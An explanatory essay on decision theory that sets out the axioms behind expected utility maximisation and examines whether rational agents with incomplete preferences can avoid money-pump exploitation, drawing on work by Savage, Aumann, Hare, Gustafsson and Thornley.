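# Why a rational agent might not maximise expected utility

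## The expected-utility model and what it assumes

Expected utility theory is the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty in economics and philosophy. An agent who follows it gives each possible result of an option a number for how good it is, multiplies that number by the result's probability, and adds up the products. The agent then prefers the option with the largest total.

Thoma's *Decision Theory* traces the idea of maximising expected utility to the 1654 correspondence about gambling between Fermat and Pascal, in which Pascal weighted sums of money by their chances. Nicolas Bernoulli then imagined a game that showed why money was the wrong quantity to use. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. The average winnings, 2 · ½ + 4 · ¼ + 8 · ⅛ + …, are infinite, yet most people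 would pay only a small sum to play. Daniel Bernoulli (in 1738) and Gabriel Cramer each proposed that gamblers should maximise expected utility instead. The modern theory rests on two proofs, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (1944) and by Leonard Savage (1954), that derive utilities from an agent's preferences.

### Terms and formula

An *outcome* is a description of the world that covers everything the agent cares about. A *lottery* is an option that yields outcomes with given probabilities. A *state* is a description of the world that settles everything the agent is uncertain about, except what it will choose. An *act* is an option described by the outcome it yields in each state. For example, going for a walk without an umbrella is the act that yields a comfortable walk if it stays dry and a miserable one if it rains.

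*Preference* is a comparison between options. "A ≽ B" means the agent finds A at least as choiceworthy as B. If A ≽ B but not B ≽ A, the agent strictly prefers A (A ≻ B). If both hold, the agent is indifferent (A ~ B). The *utility* of an outcome, u, is a number that measures where the outcome stands in these preferences.

For a lottery L that yields outcome oᵢ with probability pᵢ, the expected utility is

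EU(L) = Σᵢ pᵢ · u(oᵢ)

and for an act A, where P(s) is the agent's probability for state s and A(s) is the outcome of A in that state,

EU(A) = Σₛ P(s) · u(A(s)).

Suppose an agent's utility for money is the square root of the number of dollars, and it is offered either $50 for sure or a fair coin flip for $100 or nothing. The sure $50 has utility √50, about 7.07. The flip has expected utility ½ · √100 + ½ · √0 = 5. The agent takes the $50, although the flip also pays $50 on average. It would sell the flip for anything above $25, since √25 = 5. The flip would need a $200 prize to match the sure $50. With the same utility function, Bernoulli's game has an expected utility of about 2.41, which makes it worth about $5.83 to the agent.

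Economists usually model risk aversion with a utility function that flattens out as money increases. Schwarz, in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, finds this odd, because a person could value every extra pound as much as the last and still avoid risk. The objection has some force, because many people rank the gambles devised by Maurice Allais in a way that no utility function over money can reproduce.

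### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The expected-utility model values a lottery as a weighted sum rather than, say, by its worst prize. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived this rule from conditions on preference. In the table, pA + (1 − p)C stands for a lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise; A, B and C may themselves be lotteries.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
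| Completeness | Of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them | A ≽ B or B ≽ A |
| Transitivity | Preferences carry over from one comparison to the next | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C |
| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B | If A ≽ B ≽ C, then B ~ pA + (1 − p)C for some p from 0 to 1 |
| Independence | Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change their ranking | For 0 < p ≤ 1: A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C |

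Suppose an agent has preferences over all lotteries on a finite set of outcomes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that these preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that, for any lotteries A and B, A ≽ B exactly when EU(A) ≥ EU(B). This is a representation theorem, meaning it shows that preferences obeying certain axioms can be described as maximising some quantity.

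Completeness and transitivity rank the outcomes, and we can assign the worst a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. For any outcome in between, continuity guarantees that there is some probability p for which the agent is indifferent between that outcome and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. That p is the outcome's utility. Independence then lets us replace each prize in a lottery with its equivalent gamble without changing the ranking. If we also assume that the agent treats a lottery over lotteries as the simple lottery with the same overall chances, every lottery is equivalent to a gamble between the best and worst outcomes, and its expected utility is the chance of the best. For example, if the worst outcome is $0 and the best is $100, $50 has a utility of 0.707 for the agent with square-root utility, who is therefore indifferent between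 $50 and a 70.7% chance of $100.

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If u represents the agent's preferences, so does a · u + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* illustrates this with holidays in Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff, for a traveller who likes Cardiff best and finds Bangkok as good as a ¾ chance of Cardiff and a ¼ chance of Amsterdam. Utilities of 0, ¾ and 1 describe the traveller, and so do 1, 4 and 5. The scale and zero point are conventions, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. Ratios of differences are meaningful, since Bangkok is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on either scale. But it is not meaningful to say that one option has twice as much utility as another, or to compare one person's utilities with another's.

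### Savage's theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern treated probabilities as given. A mountaineer deciding whether to try for a summit has to supply her own probabilities, since weather statistics do not settle what will happen on the day. Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) therefore starts with preferences over acts and derives both probabilities and utilities from them.

Savage started from the idea that bets reveal beliefs. Suppose an agent can bet on heads or on tails for the same prize. If it prefers to bet on heads, it presumably thinks heads more likely. This inference is safe only if the prize is equally desirable whichever way the coin lands, and if a different prize would not have reversed the choice, so Savage made each condition an axiom. His other axioms include completeness and transitivity again, and the sure-thing principle, a counterpart of independence, which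 says that a preference between two acts does not depend on the states in which both yield the same outcome. A further axiom ensures that the states can be divided into events as improbable as one likes, for example by adding more coin tosses, so that judgements of "more likely than" can be turned into numbers. Savage proved that preferences satisfying all six axioms determine exactly one probability function and a utility function unique up to scale and zero point, and that they rank acts by expected utility.

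The agent must start with a fixed set of states, each specific enough to settle everything relevant, and a ranking of *all* acts. For Savage, an act is any assignment of outcomes to states, whether or not anyone could perform it. Thoma gives the example of an act that brings the agent great happiness even if the apocalypse comes tomorrow. Describing outcomes more carefully makes the problem worse. If lemonade is better on hot days, the outcome has to be "lemonade in hot weather", and the agent must then rank an act that yields lemonade in hot weather when the weather is cold. Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker built a theory without such acts, but in their theory preferences no longer determine a single probability function.

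Savage knew that nobody works with a complete list of states. He distinguished the "grand world", which includes every eventuality that matters to the agent, from the "small worlds" of actual decision problems. Thoma reports James Joyce's view that an agent may rationally use a small world insofar as the agent is justified in believing that they would reach the same answer using the grand world. This condition is hard to meet for an agent who cannot survey the grand world.

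### Description, calculation and obligation

The theorems establish that an agent with suitable preferences can be described as maximising expected utility. It does not follow that the agent calculates expected utilities, or that it ought to act as if it did.

An agent can satisfy every axiom without ever multiplying a probability by a utility. The theorems also don't rule out another formula that describes the same preferences equally well, so further argument is needed to show that P and u are the agent's actual beliefs and desires. Expected-utility theory could be the right standard for judging choices even if it is a poor procedure for making them. Thoma points out that this would be so if most agents were bad at calculating expected utilities and did better with simpler heuristics.

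The claim that an agent ought to maximise expected utility depends on what utility is. Savage treated utility as a convenient summary of preferences. On that view, an agent whose preferences break the axioms has no utility function to maximise, so the advice to maximise expected utility can only mean that the agent's preferences should obey the axioms. Others take utility to be a real quantity, such as strength of desire. The advice then makes sense without any theorem, but it needs its own defence. Richard Pettigrew's defence, which Thoma summarises, is that utility covers everything the agent cares about, so an uncertain agent should go by its best estimate of utility. The expectation is the best estimate because any rival weighted sum is certain to lie further from the truth than some expectation does. This argument assumes that the agent already has definite probabilities and utilities.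 For anyone who shares Savage's view, the case for maximising expected utility depends entirely on the axioms.

### Money pumps

The main kind of argument for the axioms is the *money pump*, a series of choices, known in advance, through which an agent gives up for nothing what it could have kept. The simplest target is cyclic preferences. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and who prefers less sugar whenever she tastes no difference. She can tell one lump from three, and between those she prefers the sweeter cup. If A, B and C are the cups with one, two and three lumps, her preferences are A ≻ B, B ≻ C and C ≻ A.

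She starts with A. A dealer offers to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A at a small charge. The last trade would leave her with A⁻, which is one lump, less the charge. If she prefers A to B at all, she also prefers A⁻ to B when the charge is small enough. So she accepts all three trades and pays to get back the cup she began with. As Schwarz stresses, the argument doesn't depend on money. What matters is that she ends up with something she considers worse than what she could have had by refusing every offer.

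This version fails against anyone who looks ahead. The drinker can foresee that at the last offer she would swap B for A⁻. Accepting B at the second offer would therefore leave her with A⁻, which she likes less than C. So she swaps A for C, turns down B, and loses nothing.

The dealer can respond by asking for the charge first:

1. Pay the charge and keep A, which ends the matter with A⁻.
2. If she refuses, swap A for B, which also ends the matter.
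3. If she refuses again, swap A for C or keep A.

At the third offer she would take C, so refusing the second offer means getting C. She prefers B to C, so she would accept B at the second offer. Refusing the first offer therefore means getting B, and she prefers A⁻ to B. So she accepts the first offer and pays, though she could have kept A for free by refusing all three.

A pump is *forcing* if the agent's preferences require each losing step, as they do here for a drinker who reasons backwards from the last offer. It is *non-forcing* if they only permit the losing steps, so that the agent could just as reasonably do something else at some point. A dealer cannot count on a profit from a non-forcing pump. An agent has a preference gap when it neither prefers one of two options nor is indifferent between them, and the simplest pump against such an agent is non-forcing.

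Whether an agent loses also depends on how it handles a series of choices. A *naive* agent follows whichever plan now looks best, without asking whether it will later abandon that plan. In a cycle no plan is best, because the agent prefers another option to each of A, B and C, so a naive agent needs a rule that counts all three as acceptable and rules out only A⁻. In the original pump, it may set out to get B and then, once it has B, prefer A⁻. In the revised pump, where the dealer asks for the charge first, it refuses and ends up with B or C. A *sophisticated* agent predicts its later choices and plans around them. It escapes the original pump but pays in the revised one. A *resolute* agent keeps to its original plan. If that plan is to refuse every offer, it keeps A in both pumps.

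Resolute choice seems to be a complete answer, but Gustafsson argues against it at length. At the third offer, the resolute drinker chooses one lump over three, although she prefers three. One can defend her policy because it leaves her better off than paying would. Gustafsson grants that this may be a good reason when she is making the plan, but once the third offer arrives, she can get a cup she likes better by abandoning the plan. The disagreement is over the premise that the rationality of a choice depends only on what can still be reached from it, not on earlier plans or lost opportunities. Anyone who rejects that premise can hold cyclic preferences and avoid the loss.

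Another way to avoid the cycle is to redescribe the outcomes, so that "one lump when the alternative was two" differs from "one lump when the alternative was three". But redescription could remove every other violation of transitivity too, so the axiom would exclude nothing. John Broome's remedy is to treat two outcomes as distinct only if it is not irrational to prefer one to the other. This restriction seems sensible, but it brings a judgement about reasonable preferences into a theory that had looked purely formal.

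*Money-Pump Arguments* also assumes that the mere possibility of a money pump is enough to show that an agent is irrational, because whether an agent is rational should not depend on whom it happens to meet. From these premises, Gustafsson defends completeness, transitivity and independence with money-pump arguments, and continuity with an argument that is "almost" a money pump.

### Four requirements

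Each part of the formula EU(A) = Σₛ P(s) · u(A(s)) comes from something that an agent may lack.

- **A utility function** supplies u, the value of each outcome. An agent has none of the required kind if it cannot rank all its options, or if its preferences break independence or continuity.
- **A prior** supplies P(s), the weights. A prior is the set of probabilities the agent holds before it receives the evidence in question, and an agent may have no grounds for choosing one probability function over others.
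- **Free computation** supplies the sum, and the comparison of sums across all available acts. Gustafsson likens a complete set of preferences to a calculator, which stores no list of answers but works each one out on request. Working it out still takes time, and the formula has no term for that cost.
- **A fixed world model** supplies the states s over which the sum runs and the outcomes A(s) that the acts yield in them. An agent that has left out a possibility has no term for it in the sum, not even one with a small probability.

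## Preferences with gaps: options the agent cannot rank

An agent has a utility function only if it can compare any two outcomes, and people seem unable to compare the options in some ordinary choices. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz imagined a person who could have a successful career as either a lawyer or a clarinettist, and who finds neither career better than the other. She might be indifferent, or she might have no ranking of them at all.

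### The small-improvement argument

Call the legal career Law and the other career Music. Suppose Law pays $80,000 a year, and let Law⁺ be the same career after the firm raises its offer to $81,000.

1. She prefers Law⁺ to Law, since it is the same job with more money.
2. If she were indifferent between Law and Music, she would therefore prefer Law⁺ to Music.
3. She does not prefer Law⁺ to Music. An extra $1,000 does not settle how she should spend her life.
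4. So she is not indifferent between Law and Music. Since she prefers neither, she has a preference gap.

An agent who is indifferent between two options will prefer either one if it is improved at all. If she has a preference gap, she may still be unable to rank the options after a small improvement to either, although a large enough improvement (a salary of $500,000, say) may allow her to rank them.

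Preferences can also have gaps when little is at stake. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, describe someone who cannot decide between bowling and a picnic, and then learns that the tram fare to the picnic has gone up by ten cents. The higher fare does not oblige them to go bowling, but it would if they were indifferent, as we would casually describe them.

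Step 2 relies on transitivity. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2024), in *Small amendment arguments*, prove that the argument is valid exactly when the agent's preferences over the three options obey one part of that axiom: if she prefers a first option to a second, and is indifferent between the second and a third, she prefers the first to the third. Someone who drops this condition can keep completeness. She prefers Law⁺ to Law and is indifferent between Music and each of them. This ranking has no gaps and no cycle of strict preferences. It also has best options, since Law⁺ and Music are each at least as good as every other option. *The argument from small improvement is a red herring* (2023) extends this objection, arguing that the argument can persuade only someone who already has a reason to trust transitivity more than completeness, and that one can build a reverse argument for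 someone who trusts completeness more.

The objection is correct, but it does little to help expected utility theory, which needs preferences to be both complete and transitive. According to *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009), Savage discussed how hard it is to tell indifference from incompleteness, and chose to work with the relation "is not preferred to". This relation is complete almost by definition, since of any two options, at least one is not preferred to the other. But it isn't transitive, because Law⁺ is not preferred to Music and Music is not preferred to Law, while Law⁺ *is* preferred to Law. No utility function represents these preferences, whether we call the attitude to Law and Music indifference or incompleteness.

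Whether the agent is indifferent or has a gap affects whether she is rational. If she is indifferent wherever she lacks a strict preference, she has a cycle from Law⁺ to Law to Music and back to Law⁺, with one strict preference in it. If she has gaps instead, she avoids this cycle and satisfies *Suzumura consistency*, which forbids any chain of weak preferences that leads from one option to another when the agent strictly prefers the second to the first. Van Hees and colleagues conclude that small improvements may be a problem for rational choice only if the agent's ranking is complete. This reverses the usual presumption that completeness is the safe option, although it doesn't show that gaps are harmless in general, because there are other money pumps against agents who have them.

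### Missing preferences and indeterminate ones

On a rival reading, which John Broome has defended for comparisons of value, the case is one of vagueness. Suppose the two careers differ only in income and fulfilment. Any exact rate of exchange between income and fulfilment would rank the careers, but a range of rates fits the agent's attitudes equally well, and some put Law first while others put Music first. On the gap reading, she therefore has no preference and is not indifferent either. On the vagueness reading, her preferences are complete under every way of making them precise, so it is true that she prefers Law, prefers Music or is indifferent, but it is indeterminate which.

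The vagueness reading blocks the argument at step 3. She prefers Law⁺ to Music on some acceptable rates but not on others, so it is neither true that she has this preference nor true that she lacks it. On another variant, she has a definite preference but doesn't know what it is.

We are unlikely to settle by introspection which of these readings is right, because hesitation over a career would feel much the same on all of them. But they have different consequences for choice when there are more than two options or when the agent doesn't know what each option will bring.

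### A set of utility functions

In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), Robert Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms (quoted in Lederman 2023, *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*). He thought all the axioms were inaccurate as descriptions of real life, but he found completeness hard to accept even as an ideal. He asked whether a rational person must be able to make definite comparisons between all possible lotteries. Bales and colleagues add that there are infinitely many possible outcomes, while a person can perform only finitely many computations in a lifetime.

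The usual defence is that people do eventually choose, and the would-be lawyer will take one job or the other. But she can pick Law without preferring it, as a shopper picks a tin from a supermarket shelf. If she would have been just as willing to pick Music after the raise, we can infer little from her pick about how she ranks the two jobs.

Aumann showed that an agent with incomplete preferences may still have a weaker kind of utility function. If the agent prefers A to B, A has the higher expected utility, but A may also have the higher expected utility when the agent cannot rank the two. We therefore cannot identify the gaps in the agent's preferences from a single function.

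Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok solved this problem in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (2004) by using a set of utility functions, U. For any lotteries A and B,

A ≽ B if and only if EUᵤ(A) ≥ EUᵤ(B) for every u in U,

where EUᵤ is expected utility calculated with the function u. The agent prefers A to B if every function ranks A at least as high and some function ranks it higher. It is indifferent if all the functions rank them equally. It has a gap if some function ranks A higher and another ranks B higher. Economists call this a multi-utility representation.

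The theorem keeps transitivity and independence, but replaces completeness with the trivial requirement that every lottery be at least as good as itself. It also needs a different form of continuity. If each lottery in one sequence is at least as good as its counterpart in another, and each sequence approaches a limit, then the first limit must be at least as good as the second. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom would be too strong, because it requires every outcome to be exactly as good as some gamble between the best and worst outcomes. Suppose that U contains two functions, which both assign 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst, but assign 0.4 and 0.6 respectively to Music. The agent prefers Music to the gamble if the chance of the best outcome is 40% or less, and prefers the gamble if the chance is 60% or more. Between those values the agent cannot rank the two, so no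 gamble is exactly as good as Music.

The representation is also less unique than a single utility function. We can change the scale and zero point of each function in U separately without changing any preference. We can also add a weighted average of two members to U, because if both rank A at least as high as B, so does their average. Many different sets therefore describe the same agent. The preferences do determine the largest such set, which contains every utility function that never contradicts them in ranking two lotteries.

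### Which options may the agent choose?

When a set of utility functions represents an agent's preferences, there may be no option that is at least as good as all the others. In that case, a rule that permits only such options would not permit the agent to choose any of them.

*Maximality* is a weaker rule that permits any option unless the agent prefers an alternative to it. *E-admissibility*, a rule due to the philosopher Isaac Levi, permits only options that have the highest expected utility according to at least one function in the set.

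Suppose that the agent can become a lawyer (A), become a clarinettist (B) or manage an orchestra (C), and that two functions represent its preferences. The first gives most weight to income and the second to fulfilment.

| | A: law | B: music | C: management |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| u₂ | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Average of u₁ and u₂ | 5 | 5 | 4 |

Maximality permits all three options. A scores higher than C on u₁ but lower on u₂, and B does the reverse, so the agent prefers neither to C. E-admissibility rules out C because it comes first on neither function. C also does not come first on any weighted average of the two. If u₁ has weight w and u₂ has weight 1 − w, A scores 10w and B scores 10(1 − w). One of these is always at least 5, and C always scores 4.

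C has some appeal because it guarantees a middling result on both utility functions, while A and B each score zero on one of them. But if the agent can toss a fair coin between A and B, the toss has an expected utility of 5 on both functions. The agent therefore prefers the toss to C, and maximality rules out C as well. So the two rules disagree about C only if the agent cannot, or will not, leave the choice to chance.

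How we interpret the gap also affects whether choosing C is a mistake. If the agent's preferences are complete but indeterminate, no way of making them precise makes C the best option, so choosing it looks like a mistake. If the agent really lacks a preference between C and each of the others, it is harder to say what mistake the agent would be making.

E-admissibility can give different verdicts for the same preferences, because more than one set U can represent them. If C's score rises from 4 to 6 on both functions, it is still best on neither u₁ nor u₂, so E-admissibility rules it out when U contains only those two. Adding their average to U leaves the agent's preferences unchanged, but C is best on the new function, with 6 against 5 for each of the others, so the rule now permits it. A rule for acting on one's preferences shouldn't depend on which of several equivalent sets is used to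 describe them. The natural repair is to require U to include all weighted averages of its members. Maximality doesn't have this problem, because it depends only on the preferences themselves.

Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, proposes another rule, Strong Maximality. It is stricter than maximality and always permits at least one option as long as the agent's preferences are Suzumura consistent.

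### Opaque sweetening

Caspar Hare's *Take the Sugar* (2010) contains a puzzle about gaps under uncertainty. An agent has no preference between two prizes, A and B, and would still have none if a dollar were added to either. Someone tosses a fair coin to decide which prize goes in the left box and which in the right, and the agent doesn't see the result. They then add a dollar to the right box while the agent watches. The agent may take one box.

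| | A is in the right box | B is in the right box |
|---|---|---|
| Take right | A + $1 | B + $1 |
| Take left | B | A |

When the boxes are compared state by state, the agent prefers neither. It has no preference between A + $1 and B in the first column, or between B + $1 and A in the second. But the right box is better overall, because both boxes offer an even chance of each prize and the right box adds a dollar either way.

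Hare found both lines of thought powerful. In favour of allowing the left box, he observed that the agent already knows it would have no preference if it could look inside. Against it, he observed that the dollar is a reason to take the right box and that the agent knows of no reason to take the left. He also considered a case with a single box, containing A or B, which the agent can take with or without a dollar. There the agent must obviously take the dollar, and the chances on offer are the same as in the two-box case. Hare leaned towards *prospectism*, which has the same form as E-admissibility and permits an option if and only if it maximises expected utility on some way of completing the agent's preferences. Every completion ranks A + $1 above A and B + $1 above B, so the agent must take the right box. The multi-utility representation gives the same answer, since every function in the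 set gives the right box a higher expected utility.

Bales and colleagues argue that choosing the left box is permissible. Under their principle, Competitiveness, an option is permissible if, in every state, its outcome is no worse than that of any alternative. They deny that the single-box case is a fair comparison, because the dollar gives a better outcome in every state there but in no state when there are two boxes.

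They challenge the idea that the dollar is an unopposed reason with the case of a woman who has lost her clothes in a fire. A charity tosses a coin to decide which of two boxes gets a voucher for a suit shop and which gets a voucher for a casual-clothes shop. It adds a dollar to the right box. If the coin lands heads, the casual voucher goes in the left box and the charity also adds a suit to both boxes. She would much rather have the casual voucher and a suit than any other possible outcome, so she should take the left box, the only one that might contain both. Yet if she lists the goods separately, each box gives her the same chance of each voucher and of a suit, and only the right box has the dollar. Reasons must therefore attach to whole outcomes. This is a good reply to Hare's argument from reasons, but it does not affect the overall comparison, because in the charity case the two boxes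 no longer offer the same chances of equivalent whole outcomes.

Their other objection is that prospectism's verdict is surprisingly sensitive to the odds. If A goes in the right box only when a die lands on six, prospectism permits either box, although it would still be absurd to refuse the dollar in the single-box game. This sensitivity seems less surprising given that the right box now probably holds B and the left box probably holds A, so the agent must again choose between things it cannot rank.

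Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue for choosing the right-hand box. They first dispute the idea that the agent may defer to its better-informed self. Someone who can bet on heads, bet on tails or stay out knows that with full information she would prefer one of the bets to staying out. But if the odds are poor enough, she still ought to stay out.

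Their main argument starts from *coin-flip indifference*. An agent is coin-flip indifferent between X and Y if it doesn't care whether it gets X on heads and Y on tails or the other way round. Consider four gambles over three equally likely states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | X | Z | Y |
| G₂ | Y | Z | X |
| G₃ | Z | Y | X |
| G₄ | Z | X | Y |

Suppose the agent is coin-flip indifferent between X and Y, and between Y and Z. G₁ and G₂ have the same outcome in state 2 and differ only by a swap of X and Y, so by the sure-thing principle the agent is indifferent between them. G₂ and G₃ differ by a swap of Y and Z, and G₃ and G₄ by another swap of X and Y, so the agent is indifferent between the gambles in each of these pairs too. By transitivity, the agent is indifferent between G₁ and G₄. G₁ and G₄ have the same outcome in state 3, so the sure-thing principle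 lets us ignore that state. In the other two states they differ by a swap of X and Z, so the agent is coin-flip indifferent between X and Z.

Let X be an apple, Z an orange and Y a dose of poison. The agent may be unable to rank the fruits, but both are better than poison in every respect. Surely it doesn't matter to the agent whether it gets the apple on heads and the poison on tails or the reverse, and likewise for the orange. So it must be coin-flip indifferent between the apple and the orange. In Hare's game, the left box is then exactly as good as the right box without the dollar. Adding the dollar makes the right box better in both states, so by transitivity the right box with the dollar is better than the left box.

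The argument assumes that preference gaps can be rational, which Francis and Gustafsson doubt. A defender of the left box who keeps transitivity has to reject either the sure-thing principle or the seemingly uncontroversial claim about apples and poison, and the sure-thing principle seems the likelier target. Lederman gives a separate reason to question independence, the sure-thing principle's counterpart for lotteries. He proposes Negative Dominance, the axiom that if an agent prefers one lottery to another, it prefers some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. The case of the three careers violates this axiom, because the agent prefers a coin toss between law and music to managing an orchestra but prefers neither law nor music to managing an orchestra. Lederman finds this odd, because the agent will receive only one of the lottery's prizes, not the lottery itself. He proves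 that Negative Dominance conflicts with independence if an agent has preference gaps over a sufficiently rich range of outcomes.

Francis and Gustafsson answer with a choice of pay packages. One offers $160,000 a year and 35 days of holiday. The other is an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days, which averages $150,000 and 30 days. An agent that values money and holidays linearly would sensibly prefer the first, even if it could not rank that package against either possible outcome of the gamble. Comparing averages can therefore settle a choice that comparing outcomes cannot. This seems right for an agent that cares about money and holidays separately, and it makes Negative Dominance look less compelling. Accepting that axiom would not help defend choosing the left box either, since Lederman shows that it is compatible with preferring the right one.

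### Testing for gaps

It is hard to tell whether people have gaps in their preferences, because an observer sees only their choices and has to infer the preferences. If a person's preferences are complete, choosing X when Y was available reveals that they rank X at least as high as Y. The observer can collect these comparisons and use a computer to check them quickly for contradictions.

If the person may have gaps and follows maximality, each choice reveals less. Choosing X shows only that the person prefers nothing else on the menu to it. Even if the observer knows every option the person would have been willing to choose, the rejection of Y shows only that the person prefers something on the menu to Y, not which option. The observer has to guess the preferred option for each rejected one and check whether the guesses are consistent. With ten rejections and three candidates for each, there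 are 59,049 combinations. Menus of two would remove the guesswork, but an observer working with existing data cannot choose the menus.

Cajueiro and Ribeiro (2025), in *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?*, show that dropping completeness makes the test computationally hard, and that it may even require infinitely many observations. Testing is harder still when the observer sees only some of the options a person would choose. If the observer sees a single choice from each menu, any pattern is compatible with maximality, since a person who cannot rank any of the options could choose anything. They offer tests that allow for such partial data, and use them to compare the complete and incomplete models on three existing choice experiments.

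Other economists have designed experiments to detect gaps directly. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) reports that maximising an incomplete preference best explained the choices of 22% of subjects, while maximising a utility function best explained those of 33%. In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) built a mechanism that identifies which choices under uncertainty are compatible with broad classes of complete preferences, so that any other choice reveals that the subject cannot rank the options. They found that when choices conflicted with expected utility, flexible models of complete preferences often could not explain them either.

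These results support Aumann's view that completeness describes people poorly, but they don't show that the multi-utility model is a good one. In the data from *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), failures of completeness and transitivity appear together, and a set of utility functions can accommodate only the failures of completeness.

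## Whether preference gaps can be exploited

The case for the other axioms depends partly on completeness. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the pump for transitivity assumes that the agent's preferences are complete. The pump for independence assumes completeness and transitivity, and the near-pump for continuity assumes all the other axioms. If an agent can have preference gaps without facing a sure loss, these arguments cannot show that it must obey the other axioms either.

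### The simplest pump

Suppose the would-be lawyer has an offer from a law firm at $80,000 a year (A). A recruiter tells her in advance that she will face up to two choices:

1. Keep A, or give it up for a career as a clarinettist (B).
2. If she has taken B, keep it, or give it up for A⁻, the same legal job at $79,000.

She prefers A to A⁻ but has a preference gap between B and each of them. She may swap A for B, since she doesn't prefer A to B, and then swap B for A⁻, since she doesn't prefer B to A⁻. If she makes both swaps, she ends up with a job that pays $1,000 less than the one she could have kept.

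If she were indifferent between A and B, she would prefer B to A⁻ and refuse the second swap. The gap therefore exposes her to the loss. But the pump is non-forcing, because her preferences don't require either swap. She could keep A, or take B and stop there, and in either case the recruiter wouldn't gain the $1,000.

### Gustafsson's case against the agent

Gustafsson argues that the agent is irrational even though she may escape this pump. Making both swaps is irrational, because it costs her $1,000 for nothing. If her beliefs and preferences are in order, one of the two swaps must be irrational too. Otherwise she could complete an irrational series without making a mistake at any moment, and nothing would guide her away from it. The second swap seems permissible, since A is no longer available and she doesn't prefer B to A⁻. So the mistake must be the first swap. Since whether that swap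 is rational cannot depend on what she does later, giving up A for B is irrational even if she then keeps B.

This reasoning supports a rule of precaution: do not give up an option for a later choice between a worse version of it and something else, unless you prefer the something else to the worse version. An agent who follows this rule keeps A and defeats the recruiter. Gustafsson's main argument is a longer pump that works against agents who follow it. Let A⁻⁻ be the legal job at $78,000, and B⁻ the musical career with slightly lower pay. She has gaps between all the legal and musical options. The recruiter now presents up to four choices:

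1. Take A⁻, or go on.
2. Take A⁻⁻, or go on.
3. Take B, or go on.
4. Take B⁻, or keep A.

At the fourth choice she might do either, so going on at the third risks B⁻, which is worse than B, and offers nothing she prefers to B. Precaution therefore requires her to take B at the third choice. This means that at the second choice she is in effect choosing between A⁻⁻ and B, and she might pick either. Going on at the first choice thus risks A⁻⁻, which is worse than A⁻, and offers nothing she prefers to A⁻. So she takes A⁻, although she could have kept A by refusing everything else. This pump is forcing for anyone who reasons backwards and follows the rule of precaution. If her preference gaps survive small changes in pay, the recruiter can add further rounds at the beginning until she would pay a large sum to avoid them all.

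The argument needs several premises besides precaution. One is that gaps are symmetrical, meaning that if a small pay cut to the legal job leaves the gap open, so does some small cut to the musical one. Another, also used in the coffee drinker's case, is that the rationality of a choice depends only on what can still be reached from it. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz has also questioned whether an irrational series must contain an irrational choice. Suppose two utility functions represent her preferences. One ranks B above A and A above A⁻, and the other ranks A above A⁻ and A⁻ above B. Swapping A for B raises utility on the first function and swapping B for A⁻ raises it on the second, but making both swaps lowers it on both.

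Gustafsson objects that a function which favours B over A supports the first swap only if the agent ignores the second, or wrongly expects to refuse it. Even then, he argues, the irrationality of the whole series gives her no guidance at any particular moment. One could reply that it does guide her at the second swap, where accepting A⁻ would be irrational because she has already given up A. Gustafsson recognises this reply, which amounts to rejecting the premise that only reachable options matter. Most of the disagreement about preference gaps is about that premise.

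### A policy for avoiding the loss

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed a policy of never choosing an option you consider worse than one you have already turned down. The would-be lawyer may still give up A for B, but she won't then accept A⁻.

Thornley gives a short proof that such a policy never makes her act against her preferences, assuming that her strict preferences are transitive, that she knows in advance which trades she will face, and that she can reason backwards from her later choices. A resolute coffee drinker, by contrast, does act against her preferences when she takes a cup she likes less.

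Suppose she can take X or go on to a choice between Y and Z. If she preferred X to both Y and Z, she would foresee ending up with something worse and take X. Now suppose she goes on, and the policy requires her to act against a preference at the second choice. Then it must forbid one option, say Y, because she prefers X to Y, and leave her with Z, although she prefers Y to Z. By transitivity, she also prefers X to Z. But then she prefers X to both Y and Z, so she would have taken X and never reached the second choice.

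Transitivity ensures that she never prefers a forbidden option to a permitted one, and the other two assumptions that she never reaches a choice where every option is forbidden. Thornley adds that the proof extends to longer series of choices.

The policy also blocks Gustafsson's longer pump. By the fourth choice the agent has already turned down B, so she refuses B⁻ and keeps A. At the third choice she can therefore take B or go on to A, and might do either. At the first two choices, going on leads to A or B. A is better than A⁻ and A⁻⁻, and B is not worse than either of them. Even an agent who follows the rule of precaution should now go on, because doing so might bring something better and cannot bring anything worse. She ends up with A or B without paying anything.

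Gustafsson regards an option that is no longer available as a sunk cost, which should not influence the choice between the remaining options. This objection is stronger against the resolute coffee drinker, who acts against her present preference for the sake of an old plan, than against the lawyer. The lawyer has no preference between B and A⁻ and has to choose somehow, so she can use her earlier choice as a tie-breaker without acting against her preferences.

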